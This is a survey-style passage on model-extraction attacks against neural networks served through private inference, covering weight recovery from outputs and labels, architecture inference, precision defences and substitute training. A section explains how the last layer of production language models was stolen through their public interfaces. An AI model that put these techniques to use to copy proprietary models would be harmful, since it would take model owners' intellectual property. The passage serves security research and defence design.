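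In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out the best direction in which to wiggle. Their version of the sign test made no errors on their benchmark and needed 30% to 74% fewer queries than the original.

### Recovering the architecture too

These attacks all assume that the client knows the number and size of the layers. Two papers from September 2026 drop this assumption by using information that the client collects anyway.

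In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess the width of a layer in a fully connected network, starting at one neuron and adding one at a time. If the guess is too high by k, the signatures in the next layer end in exactly k zeros, because they include weights for k neurons that don't exist. The sign test provides a second check. With the right width, exactly one of the two moves away from a critical point leaves the output unchanged. If the guess is too low, both moves change the output, because they disturb neurons the client doesn't know about. The client uses a separate test to detect when it has reached the last hidden layer. Shen and colleagues completed such attacks on a range of networks, including some with layers wider than their inputs.

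Convolutional networks have additional hidden properties, such as the filter size and the stride, which is how far the filters move at each step. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer these from the positions of the zeros in the recovered vectors. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from one small patch of the image, so its vector is zero everywhere else. The width of the patch is the filter size, and the distance between neighbouring patches is the stride. Patches cut off at the edge of the image reveal padding, and the number of different weight patterns is the number of filters.

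Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, creates a second kind of kink, a change in slope where two values in a window tie for the maximum. At such a point the client recovers the difference between two shifted copies of the same filter, and the distance between windows reveals the pooling step. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested. For a small network with two convolutional layers, the full extraction took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. About 214,000 of those queries were enough to recover the architecture, and a client recovering the weights would have made them anyway.

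This weakens the extra protection that Gazelle gives to the architecture, since a client can now work out the filter sizes and the convolutional layers from numerical predictions. Gazelle's dummy neurons would not help much either, because a neuron that never affects the output causes no kinks in the predictions. The client would recover the smaller network without the dummy neurons.

### Networks without kinks

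Carlini and colleagues thought most of their assumptions could be relaxed, but not piecewise linearity. A smooth activation function has no critical points where the slope suddenly changes.

The first extensions still targeted activation functions with a kink. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked networks with PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. The attack recovers signatures as before, but the 2020 sign test fails because PReLU does not block negative values. Chen and colleagues instead recover the sign and slope together. They also extended the attack to services that return the probabilities of the top few classes instead of raw scores, and the number of classes returned made little difference. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference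 between their logits, so probabilities reveal nearly as much as raw scores. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time.

At the Crypto 2026 conference, Asselineau and colleagues extended extraction to a broad class of smooth activations. According to Zhang and colleagues, that method needs very precise outputs and may recover only some of the parameters. The attack by Zhang and colleagues needs much less precision because it exploits a feature of private inference.

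Protocols based on secret sharing compute with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. In the toy protocol modulo 101, a value inside the network that rises from 50 to 51 becomes −50 for the next layer, and the output jumps. A client that gradually increases an input can find the jump and learn that some internal value has just reached the limit. This gives the client an equation in the weights, much as a critical point does, even if the activation function is smooth. Zhang and colleagues used such jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activations.

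The client is following the rules here, because the ideal-world definition allows it to choose an unusually large input. The server can't see the input, so it can't reject it for being too large. The protocol's designer can prevent the jumps by allowing a wider range of numbers or by clipping values during the computation, though either change makes the computation somewhat slower.

### Inputs, precision and size

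Extraction also depends on the freedom to choose inputs, since the client has to query points that no ordinary user would send. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a service could look for such queries, and say that detecting them, adding noise to the computation or returning only the label would each easily defeat their attack. An ordinary web service can inspect what its users send, but a private inference server sees only ciphertexts and random-looking shares. Encrypting the input therefore makes the network easier to copy, because the server can count a client's queries but can't judge whether they look suspicious.

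Precision is a more serious limit. The attacks of 2020 and 2023, and most since, assume that the network computes with 64-bit numbers and returns them in full. If the service in the running example rounds its outputs to one decimal place, small steps can give the wrong slope. From the critical point, a step of 0.01 in x₁ should give 1.06, but the service returns 1.1, so the slope appears to be 10 instead of 6. A step of 0.001 returns 1.0, and the kink disappears. But a step of 0.5 returns exactly 4, which gives the correct slope of 6.

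Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested how rounding outputs affects extraction in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT. With full 64-bit outputs, the 2020 attack succeeded in eight of nine trials on small networks. With outputs rounded to 32 bits, it failed in all nine, although the rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. They then wrote an attack that takes the largest steps it can without crossing another kink. On two networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, it worked in every trial at 20 bits or more, in five of six at 18 bits and in one of six at 16.

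Noman and colleagues set a loose standard for success, allowing a copy's average error to be up to half the average size of the output. The best copies, made from 32-bit outputs, had errors of about 10⁻⁴, so none came close to the exactness achieved in 2020. Rounding to 16 bits changes the outputs by only five parts in a million, which few users would notice, despite the title's warning that rounding is not free. The threshold may not hold against other attacks or networks, though. Noman and colleagues also report a preliminary success at 8 bits on a network with two hidden layers. Rounding the weights instead of the outputs protects much less, because it only slightly moves the network's sharp kinks.

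Large steps work on small networks because the kinks are far apart. With more neurons, the kinks are closer together, and a step big enough to change the rounded output is more likely to cross another neuron's kink. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe this problem even for 64-bit arithmetic. A large network may therefore be safe at 16 bits when a small one would not be. Xu, Zhang and Wang also examined the effect of finite precision on these attacks in a 2026 paper.

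In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) conclude that the query-based attacks don't apply to the large convolutional image networks they study. They infer this from the attacks' stated requirements rather than from trying them. The networks compute in 16-bit floating point, a common format on graphics processors in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. A network's shape matters as well as its size. Chen and colleagues found that slope-based attacks fail on highly expansive networks, whose layers are much wider than their inputs. Zhang and colleagues have since partly overcome this by combining information from many critical points.

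Because of these limits, the figure of three million queries does not apply directly to private inference. Private inference protocols often use short fixed-point numbers, about 20 bits in Gazelle's case, and round inside the network as well as at the end. Most extraction experiments have not tested those conditions. The attack by Zhang and colleagues targets them and suggests that low precision introduces weaknesses of its own.

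### The last layer of a language model

An honest client can recover one layer of a language model exactly, even though the attacks described so far don't work on language models. These models are far too large, and their users send words, which cannot be changed by small amounts such as 0.01.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h hidden numbers by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logits cannot vary independently. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then the third logit is always the sum of the first two. One prompt might give (2, 5, 7) and another (4, −1, 3), but every answer lies in the same plane. A client that collects enough answers can see that they fill only two dimensions, and so learn h.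 The plane also determines W, up to the choice of coordinates for the hidden numbers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models through their ordinary interfaces for less than $20. They found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the exact value of h for gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

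The choice of coordinates leaves h² numbers undetermined, about a million for ada. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement from the 2024 paper that roughly halves this. Just before the last layer, many models rescale the hidden numbers so that they lie on a sphere. The matrix W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, which contains the logits. The client can fit the ellipsoid's shape and undo the stretching, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. The missing information is of little use to a thief, because the layer beneath can absorb any change of coordinates without affecting the output.

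The 2026 paper also recovers the width of a bottleneck one layer further down, but not the weights. The points (t, t²) depend on a single number t, yet they don't lie on a straight line, so a method that counts straight directions finds two dimensions. Similarly, a layer that passes its data through a narrow bottleneck and then applies a nonlinear function can produce hidden states that spread over many directions but have few degrees of freedom. Measuring the dimension of the curved surface they lie on, instead of the flat space around it, reveals the bottleneck's width.

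A private inference protocol that gives the client all the logits makes the last-layer attack easy. Each run gives the client one complete logit vector, so slightly more than h runs, where h is the model's hidden dimension, are enough to find h and the last layer. For a model the size of babbage, that is a little over 2,000 runs. If the protocol instead picks the winning token before anything reaches the client, the client has no logit vectors to collect.

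## What remains when the client sees only a label

With a few more secure comparisons, a private inference protocol can return only a hard label. If there are two classes, the client then gets one bit per query instead of a 64-bit number. Carlini and colleagues expected this to defeat extraction, and Chen and colleagues note that later work on numerical outputs, up to 2024, also called it a defence.

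Hard labels stop the differential attack at its first step. The attack finds critical points by tracking the slope of the output, which a client can't measure from labels alone. The client gets the same label, such as "dog", on both sides of almost every critical point. It can detect only a change of label, which shows that two logits are equal there and doesn't reveal any hidden neuron's value. But the points where the label changes form a surface whose shape depends on the weights.

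### Bends in the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. Within one linear region every logit is a linear function, so the boundary is flat there. It can bend only where it crosses into another region, at an input where some neuron's value before ReLU is zero. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, call such an input a dual point because it lies on both the decision boundary and the neuron's critical surface (the set of all its critical points). Other researchers call it an intersection point.

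The running example always has the label 1, so it has no decision boundary. A small variant does:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁) + 0.1

The label is 1 if f is positive and 0 otherwise. Take x₁ to be positive, so that the second neuron is active. Where the first neuron is inactive, f is 0.1 − x₁, and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.1. Where that neuron is active, f is x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.9, and the boundary is the sloped line x₁ + 4x₂ = 0.9. The two pieces meet at (0.1, 0.2), where 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 is zero, and a client can find this point from labels alone.

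1. The inputs (0, 0) and (0.2, 0) have different labels. The client repeatedly halves the interval between them and arrives at the boundary point (0.1, 0).
2. It does the same a little higher up, gets (0.1, 0.05), and extends the line through the two points.
3. The label keeps changing across this line until x₂ reaches 0.2. At (0.1, 0.3) the label is 1 on both sides, so the boundary has turned away. The client narrows down the turning point to (0.1, 0.2).
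4. To measure the new direction, the client raises x₁ by 0.04 and searches for the boundary again. It has to lower x₂ by 0.01, so the boundary now runs along x₁ + 4x₂ = 0.9.

One dual point shows that the neuron's critical line passes through (0.1, 0.2) but doesn't show the line's direction. In a larger network, the boundary usually crosses the same line elsewhere. If the client finds a second crossing at (0.3, 0.1), the line through both points is x₁ + 2x₂ = 0.5. That gives the neuron's signature (the ratio 1:2) and the constant −0.5, as the numerical outputs did.

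With three inputs, two flat pieces of boundary meet along a line that lies in the neuron's critical plane. One line doesn't determine the plane, but two different lines from the same neuron do. Two lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the client can use this test to sort its dual points by neuron. With d inputs, each bend gives d − 2 of the d − 1 dimensions of the critical surface. The client then works through the deeper layers one at a time, as it does with numerical outputs.

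### Why the sign is harder

The client still has to learn on which side of the critical surface the neuron is active. With numerical outputs, it can compare how fast the output changes on each side. A client that sees only labels can find a bend in the decision boundary, but the bend is consistent with the neuron being active on either side.

In the example, the boundary's normals (the vectors perpendicular to it) are (1, 0) below the bend and (1, 4) above it. An active neuron adds a multiple of its signature, here (1, 2), to the normal. The client can write (1, 4) as 2 · (1, 2) − (1, 0), which implies that the neuron is active above the bend. But it can also write (1, 0) as 2 · (1, 2) − (1, 4), which implies that the neuron is active below. Because the client knows each normal only up to a scale factor, it has no reason to prefer either equation.

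Chen and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind at Asiacrypt 2024. The attack has to try combinations of signs, and they estimated that it takes about n · 2^(n² + n + k) steps for a network with n hidden neurons in k layers. That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, and about 10¹²⁸ for 20 neurons in two layers, which is far beyond any computer. Their bound on the number of queries also doubles with each added neuron, although Carlini and colleagues later described it as polynomial. The attack works only on networks with a single output, and the networks it copied had at most four hidden neurons.

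The 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which appeared at Eurocrypt 2025, replaced the guessing with a measurement. The client starts at a dual point and walks along the boundary in both directions until it reaches another bend, ignoring bends from layers it has already copied. On the active side, the target neuron adds to the changes in later layers, so a later neuron tends to reach its critical point sooner. The shorter walk is therefore more often on the active side. A rough calculation suggests that later neurons' values change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side as on the inactive side, and the measured ratio averaged about 1.2. As in the neuron wiggle, the client takes a vote over many points. If each comparison is right only 55% of the time, the client needs about 1,000 of them to be 99% confident.

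Carlini and colleagues concluded that the number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. They reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons, but a client could not have carried out their experiment. The code computed the boundary's normals from the network's own gradients instead of searching for them with queries, and it attacked each layer on the assumption that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The experiment also left out the time needed to sort the dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The result supports the geometry and the voting rule, but it doesn't show that a client with only labels could recover the network despite the errors that build up.

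### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that the attack is polynomial also assumes that the client can find dual points for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, objected that some neurons hardly ever switch between active and inactive. They trained networks with 20 layers of weights and 256 neurons per hidden layer on images of digits and clothing, then used random inputs to measure how often each neuron switched. For the most lopsided neuron in each layer, the probability of being in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth.

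The attack finds a neuron's dual points roughly in proportion to how often the neuron switches between active and inactive. If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). For a neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion, that probability is about two in a billion.

Missing a neuron that is always inactive does no harm, because the neuron contributes nothing to the output, but one that is always active (Ito and colleagues call it persistent) affects every later layer. They tested an attack on the tenth layer in which the client had missed a single persistent neuron in the ninth. The error in the recovered signatures shrank at first as they added dual points, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks.

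Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that ReLU does nothing to a neuron that is always active. Suppose the persistent neuron's value is p = x₁ + 3x₂ + 100, and a neuron in the next layer computes 2h + 5p − 600, where h is the output of a neuron the client has already copied. Substituting for p gives

2h + 5x₁ + 15x₂ − 100.

The client can find dual points for this next neuron and, with enough of them, recover the four coefficients up to a common factor. The ratio 5:15 simplifies to 1:3, the persistent neuron's signature. The persistent neuron's sign and constant don't matter, because the copy applies no ReLU to it and absorbs the constant into the next layer. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the client recovers only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the neurons' combined effect. In tests on networks with up to 13 persistent neurons in one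 layer, the recovered mixtures matched the true weights almost exactly.

The copy is correct on any input where every neuron it treats as fixed stays in its usual state. If there are m such neurons and each leaves that state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − mε of inputs. With 20 such neurons and an ε of one in a billion, it is wrong on at most one input in 50 million.

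The objection therefore defeats the polynomial claim for a client that must recover every neuron separately, but it matters much less if the copy may fail on a tiny share of inputs. The exponential trend is also an observation about particular trained networks and random inputs, not a theorem about all clients. A client that deliberately searches for a neuron's rare state might find it sooner than random sampling suggests. Neither side had yet shown the attack working on a trained deep network with realistic numerical errors, and Ito and colleagues described both methods as entirely theoretical in this respect.

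### Extraction from labels alone

Sorting the dual points was the first obstacle to be overcome. The method from Eurocrypt does a slow matrix calculation for each pair of points. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, roughly estimate the neuron's signature from each single bend and group the points whose estimates are nearly parallel. This sorted 2,000 dual points in about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the older method. Using only labels, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers of a small digit classifier, and 26 of the 64 in the third.

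They also extended the attack to convolutional networks with max pooling. Because the neurons in a convolutional layer share their filters, the client can combine bends caused by different neurons to recover one set of weights. On LeNet-5, a classic small image network, they recovered both convolutional layers in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. That is roughly 13 times the 164 million or so needed by an earlier attack on these layers that used numerical outputs. Sun and colleagues had earlier used labels to attack networks with average pooling.

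*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. An updated version of the Eurocrypt paper already contained a complete attack, but on an artificial network. Its designers had chosen perpendicular weight vectors and adjusted the constants so that each neuron was active about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

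Ito and colleagues find the signs without further queries by checking which of the two normals at a bend the other neurons can produce on their own. In the earlier example, the other neuron has the signature (1, 0). The normal below the bend, (1, 0), is a multiple of that signature, but the normal above, (1, 4), is not, so the target neuron must be active above the bend.

This test is decisive only if the other neurons' signatures can't combine to produce every possible normal. Where they can, the client measures the angle between the target's signature and each normal at many dual points. The angle varies more on the active side, because the signature is part of the normal there. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this statistical test got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 dual points per neuron. Walking along the boundary from the same points got 337 right. Both methods started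 from exact signatures and exact earlier layers, and the walking method also read the network's internal values.

The complete attack had no such help. It also had to deal with groups of dual points that appear to belong to one neuron in the current layer but come from a later layer or a shared piece of decision boundary. Ito and colleagues reject a false group by checking whether the decision boundary bends where the supposed neuron would make it bend. They fill in missing weights by searching for more informative dual points or by using cross-layer extraction. The target networks had 784 inputs, 10 classes and 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

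| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Same label on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.477% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.744% |

Collecting dual points took nearly all of the queries, about 265,000 per point. The neurons missing from the table were inactive on at least 99% of Gaussian inputs.

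The last column measures agreement on 100,000 inputs with every pixel drawn at random from a bell curve. These inputs look like television static, so the column does not measure how often the copy agrees with the original on images of digits or clothes. The attack leaves out neurons that are nearly always inactive on static, but they may be active on real images. High agreement also means little if the network assigns most static to one class.

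A direct comparison of the weights is better evidence. After matching the neurons and scaling each weight vector to length 1, Ito and colleagues found that every recovered hidden neuron's vector was within 10⁻⁵ of the original. The copy of the four-layer digit network still gave a different label on about 1,500 of the 100,000 inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and missing neurons may cause such disagreements. This copy has all 64 hidden neurons, which points to numerical errors.

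Hard labels therefore no longer prevent the extraction of small ReLU networks in principle, but they greatly increase the number of queries needed. The four-layer targets have only about 13,500 parameters. With numerical outputs, the 2020 attack used three million queries to copy a shallower network with seven times as many parameters. Gazelle took 30 milliseconds to classify a digit in 2018. At that speed, 5.3 billion consecutive queries would take five years, and 106 billion would take a century. Running many queries in parallel would shorten this, if the server allowed it.

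The attack also assumes high-precision arithmetic, because the client has to locate the boundary precisely to measure its direction. In a protocol with 20-bit numbers, the client can move an input only in fixed steps, and rounding inside the network makes the boundary slightly jagged. The client would have to distinguish these irregularities from real bends.

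## Training a substitute on the model's predictions

Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion labels to recover a network with 64 hidden neurons. A client that only wants a network that behaves similarly needs far fewer. It can send ordinary inputs, record the predictions, and train its own network, called a substitute, using the predictions as labels. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used 1,000 labels to train a substitute that agreed with an image classifier with 21 million parameters on 82% of test images. With 45,000 labels, agreement rose to 97%.

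The client can also choose its inputs as it goes along, which is called active learning. After a first round of training, it looks for inputs on which the substitute's predictions have low confidence, queries the original model on those, and trains the substitute again.

A toy example shows why so few queries can be enough. Suppose a public network turns any pet photo into one number, between 0 and 1 for ordinary cat photos and between 3 and 4 for ordinary dog photos. The service uses the same number and answers "dog" above 1.7. A client queries a cat photo at 0.5 and a dog photo at 3.5, then sets its substitute's threshold halfway between them, at 2. The substitute now agrees with the service on every ordinary photo, but the two disagree on a strange photo that scores 1.8. If the client can produce strange photos, it can query one at 2, where its substitute's prediction is least certain.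 The service answers "dog", so the client lowers its threshold to 1.25, halfway between 0.5 and 2. Each further query like this halves the range that could contain the service's threshold.

Most of the substitute's ability here came from the public network, before the client sent any queries. Attacks that solve for the weights don't benefit from a public network in this way, because they must determine every parameter from the outputs. Chen and Fan estimate that solving for a neural network's weights from numerical outputs takes roughly 10 to 200 queries per parameter. Of the four learning-based attacks they list, two use less than one query per parameter, and one of those uses far less.

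### The first attacks on prediction services

In an early attack, described in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a network trained on census data, with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. They sent it random inputs and trained a network of the same shape on the class probabilities it returned. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 94.3% of random inputs, and with 11,125 it agreed on 99.99%.

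When similar networks returned only labels, the attack needed about 100 queries per parameter, or 108,200 on average, to reach 98.2%. Active learning helped considerably against linear models but hardly at all against neural networks. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, 108,200 queries would have cost $54. Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether an attacker with a larger budget would save money compared with paying for the service. Simpler models were much cheaper to copy. Copying a digit classifier with no hidden layer, hosted by Amazon, took 650 queries and cost seven cents.

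Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute for a different purpose, which was to find adversarial examples for the original. Their main target was a digit classifier trained and hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a first substitute. From each image x they then made a new one:

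x′ = x + 0.1 · sign(∂F_c/∂x)

Here c is the label that the service gave to x, and F_c is the substitute's score for that label. The formula shifts every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score. The service labelled the new images, and the next round of training used the old and new ones together. Six doublings increased the set from 100 images to 6,400.

The finished substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. Starting from 150 digits from a standard test set instead raised this to 81%. Even so, the MetaMind classifier misclassified 79% and 84% of the adversarial examples that Papernot and colleagues built using the two substitutes. Similar attacks caused models hosted by Google and Amazon to misclassify 89% and 96% of adversarial examples. A client can therefore deceive the original with a copy that is too inaccurate to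 serve as a rival product.

These were commercial services, but the researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. The experiments show that the interfaces allowed copying, but they don't show that anyone was copying other customers' models.

In 2019 Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced Knockoff Nets, an attack that doesn't need inputs from the target's own subject area. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes a client that knows nothing about the target's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean. The client sends photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, receives a full list of class probabilities for each, and trains a publicly available pretrained network to reproduce them. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists the targets, which included classifiers for bird species, indoor scenes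 and diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in Gazelle's hospital example.

A photo of a truck has no correct retinopathy grade, but the probabilities the target returns for it still show much more than a label alone would about how the target responds to shapes and textures. In one of the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues compiled, the attackers sent 100,000 unrelated photos to a classifier that was 94.6% accurate. Their substitute reached 88.2% accuracy when the target returned probabilities and 53.6% when it returned labels.

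### How much of the agreement comes from the queries

A substitute may agree with the original because the attacker copied it, or because both networks have learned the same task well. Jagielski and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these explanations. Their target had 193 million parameters and had learned from a billion Instagram photos that the attacker could not see. The attacker queried the target with about 130,000 ImageNet photos, one for every 1,500 parameters, and trained a substitute on the probabilities it returned. The substitute agreed with the target 88.2% of the time, by a measure based on each network's top five classes.

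Another network, trained in the same way on ImageNet's public labels without querying the target, agreed with the target 86.3% of the time. With all 1.3 million training photos, agreement was 96.2% with queries and 95.1% without. In this case the queries added only one or two percentage points. A fidelity score on its own therefore exaggerates what a service has given away, and few studies report the no-query baseline needed to correct it.

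The client can also train its substitute on inputs that it never sends. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which trains a network on a few labelled images and on its own predictions for many unlabelled ones. This raised the substitute's fidelity from 53.6% to 88.8% with 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 87.4% to 94.0% with 4,000 queries. The attacker had all of the target's training images without their labels, which is a generous assumption for a private medical service but reasonable where public images are plentiful.

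A substitute can be more accurate than the original if it starts from a pretrained network. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues attacked had been trained from scratch and was 93.6% accurate. They trained a substitute on the labels it predicted, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the substitute was 96.7% accurate. It agreed with the original on only 93.5% of images, partly because it correctly classified some images that the original got wrong.

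### Query budgets and results

Oliynyk and colleagues provide the most systematic recent measurements. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 180 combinations of substitute architecture, data, query budget and selection method. The attacker received only labels. The table shows their results for the most accurate target, which classified 97.1% of test images correctly. The substitutes had a smaller architecture than the target, and the attacker picked the queries at random.

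| Queries | Fidelity with the target's own training images | Fidelity with similar public images | Fidelity with AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 94.1% | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

The choice of query images matters more than most other factors. An attacker with 5,000 of the target's training images did nearly as well as one with 20,000 similar public images. Images generated with Stable Diffusion were too easy to classify, so querying more of them barely helped. Active learning made better use of them and reached 75.6% accuracy with 10,000 queries. Most earlier attacks without real images used millions of queries. Some were more accurate, including one that reached 87.9% from labels with eight million queries.

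Knowing the architecture made little difference. A substitute with the target's architecture did slightly worse than the smaller one at 1,000 queries (81.8%) and slightly better at 45,000 (96.8%). Papernot and colleagues had also found that the number and size of layers had little effect on their attack, and that replacing ReLU with a smooth activation did not significantly weaken it.

The method doesn't depend on precise outputs either. On simple classifiers without hidden layers, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels. The 2020 weight-recovery attack failed in every trial when Noman and colleagues rounded the outputs to 32 bits. The roughly 20-bit arithmetic of a protocol like Gazelle is therefore a much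 smaller obstacle to training a substitute than to solving for the weights. Deliberately wrong answers offered little protection in tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, where changing about 1% of the labels usually lowered the substitute's performance by no more than one percentage point.

The client needs relevant inputs, or at least natural ones. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, their substitutes failed to learn. The client also needs the computing power to train a network, which may cost more than the queries if the target is large.

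Attackers have used the same procedure on language models and on systems that translate images or play games. The query budgets above don't apply to a chatbot, because it can produce any text instead of choosing one of ten labels. Two good answers to the same prompt may share few words, so even measuring fidelity would require deciding which differences between answers matter.

### Why training stops short of an equivalent copy

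More queries bring a substitute closer to the original but don't make it equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues trained several copies of a clothing classifier on the same labels. Where two copies disagree, chance events in training must have decided the answer, such as the random starting weights and the order in which the network sees the data. Even when the researchers matched both to the original's, tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic remained, and agreement on test images was at most 93.7%. On adversarial examples it was between 65% and 74%.

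They concluded that even an attacker with the original's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% without controlling this randomness. That limit is specific to one small clothing classifier. Their copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.6%, and the best CIFAR-10 copy by Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8%.

The disagreements tend to be on images that the original misclassifies. That best copy gave the same answer as the original on 98% of the images that the original classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it got wrong. The classifier trained from scratch matched 21% of the original's wrong answers. A substitute that learns the task from other images will usually reproduce the original's correct answers, but the original's mistakes depend on the details of that one network. An accurate network is therefore easier to copy than an inaccurate one. Oliynyk and colleagues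 describe the original's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but this is only a tendency, since one of their substitutes agreed with its target on 91.95% of images although the target was 91.76% accurate.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof by Das and colleagues that algorithms using only noisy averages over their data, including ordinary gradient descent, need exponentially more examples as a network gets deeper to learn one with random weights. Training a substitute therefore offers no general guarantee of success. Trained networks are evidently easier to learn than random ones, as the results above show, so the theorem doesn't predict the outcome of a real attack. The weight-recovery attacks avoid this obstacle because they compare individual outputs on either side of a kink instead of averaging over many.

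The client also can't easily tell how well its substitute matches the model. It can hold back some queries as a test, but these come from the same source as its training inputs. With 45,000 generated images, the client measured 97.5% agreement on its own test, while agreement on real CIFAR-10 images was 74.0%. With the similar public images, it underestimated agreement, measuring 83.5% when the true figure was 91.8%, because those images were harder than the target's.

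### Substitutes trained through private inference

In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack while designing a private inference system. The client in their threat model follows the protocol and learns only class probabilities. One target was an ordinary classifier for 101 kinds of object, built on a public pretrained network. The client queried the target with ImageNet photos and trained a substitute on the answers, starting from the same public weights. After 6,400 queries, the substitute was 93.1% accurate, against 94.5% for the target. The experiment didn't measure how often the two models agreed, so it doesn't show how many of the target's mistakes the substitute copied.

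An attacker can feasibly make 6,400 queries even when the cryptography is slow. The faster of two hybrid protocols that Wei and colleagues use for comparison takes 145 seconds to run a full image network of this type. At that speed, 6,400 queries would take about 11 days and transfer about 7 terabytes. The 5.3 billion queries of the hard-label attack would take more than 24,000 years.

Their own system, Gecko, is much faster because the client runs the public network without encryption, and the server applies only a small private predictor to the encrypted result. A query to the 101-class model takes 2.2 seconds, so 6,400 queries take about four hours. The resulting substitute was 85.7% accurate, against 95.5% for the target. This design gives the client more information than ordinary private inference does, because the client knows the exact input to the private predictor. Wei and colleagues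 try to limit this advantage by drawing features from every level of the public network. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, substitutes were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate against a simpler design that used only the final level.

However, substitute training may not be the strongest attack on this system. In its standard form, Gecko's private predictor is linear, and its inputs are about 104,000 numbers that the client computes. The probabilities reveal the differences between the logits, so the client could solve for the predictor directly, as the hospital did with the lab's risk score, using about 104,000 sufficiently varied queries. At 2.2 seconds each, the queries would take less than three days, though noise from the encryption would limit the result's accuracy.

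## What a client gains by changing values inside the protocol

A client that follows the protocol controls only the network's input. In a hybrid protocol such as Gazelle or Delphi, a client that deviates can also change the values between the layers. Adding 5 to its share of a value adds 5 to the value itself, whatever that value is.

The server can't detect when a client changes its shares, because the protocol hides them to keep the client's data private. The client encrypts the shares that it sends to a linear layer. It enters its shares into a garbled circuit by oblivious transfer, which gives it the scrambled labels for its number without revealing to the server which labels it took. The server can't be allowed to inspect the share either, because it could then add its own share and read the client's data.

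### Switching off ReLU

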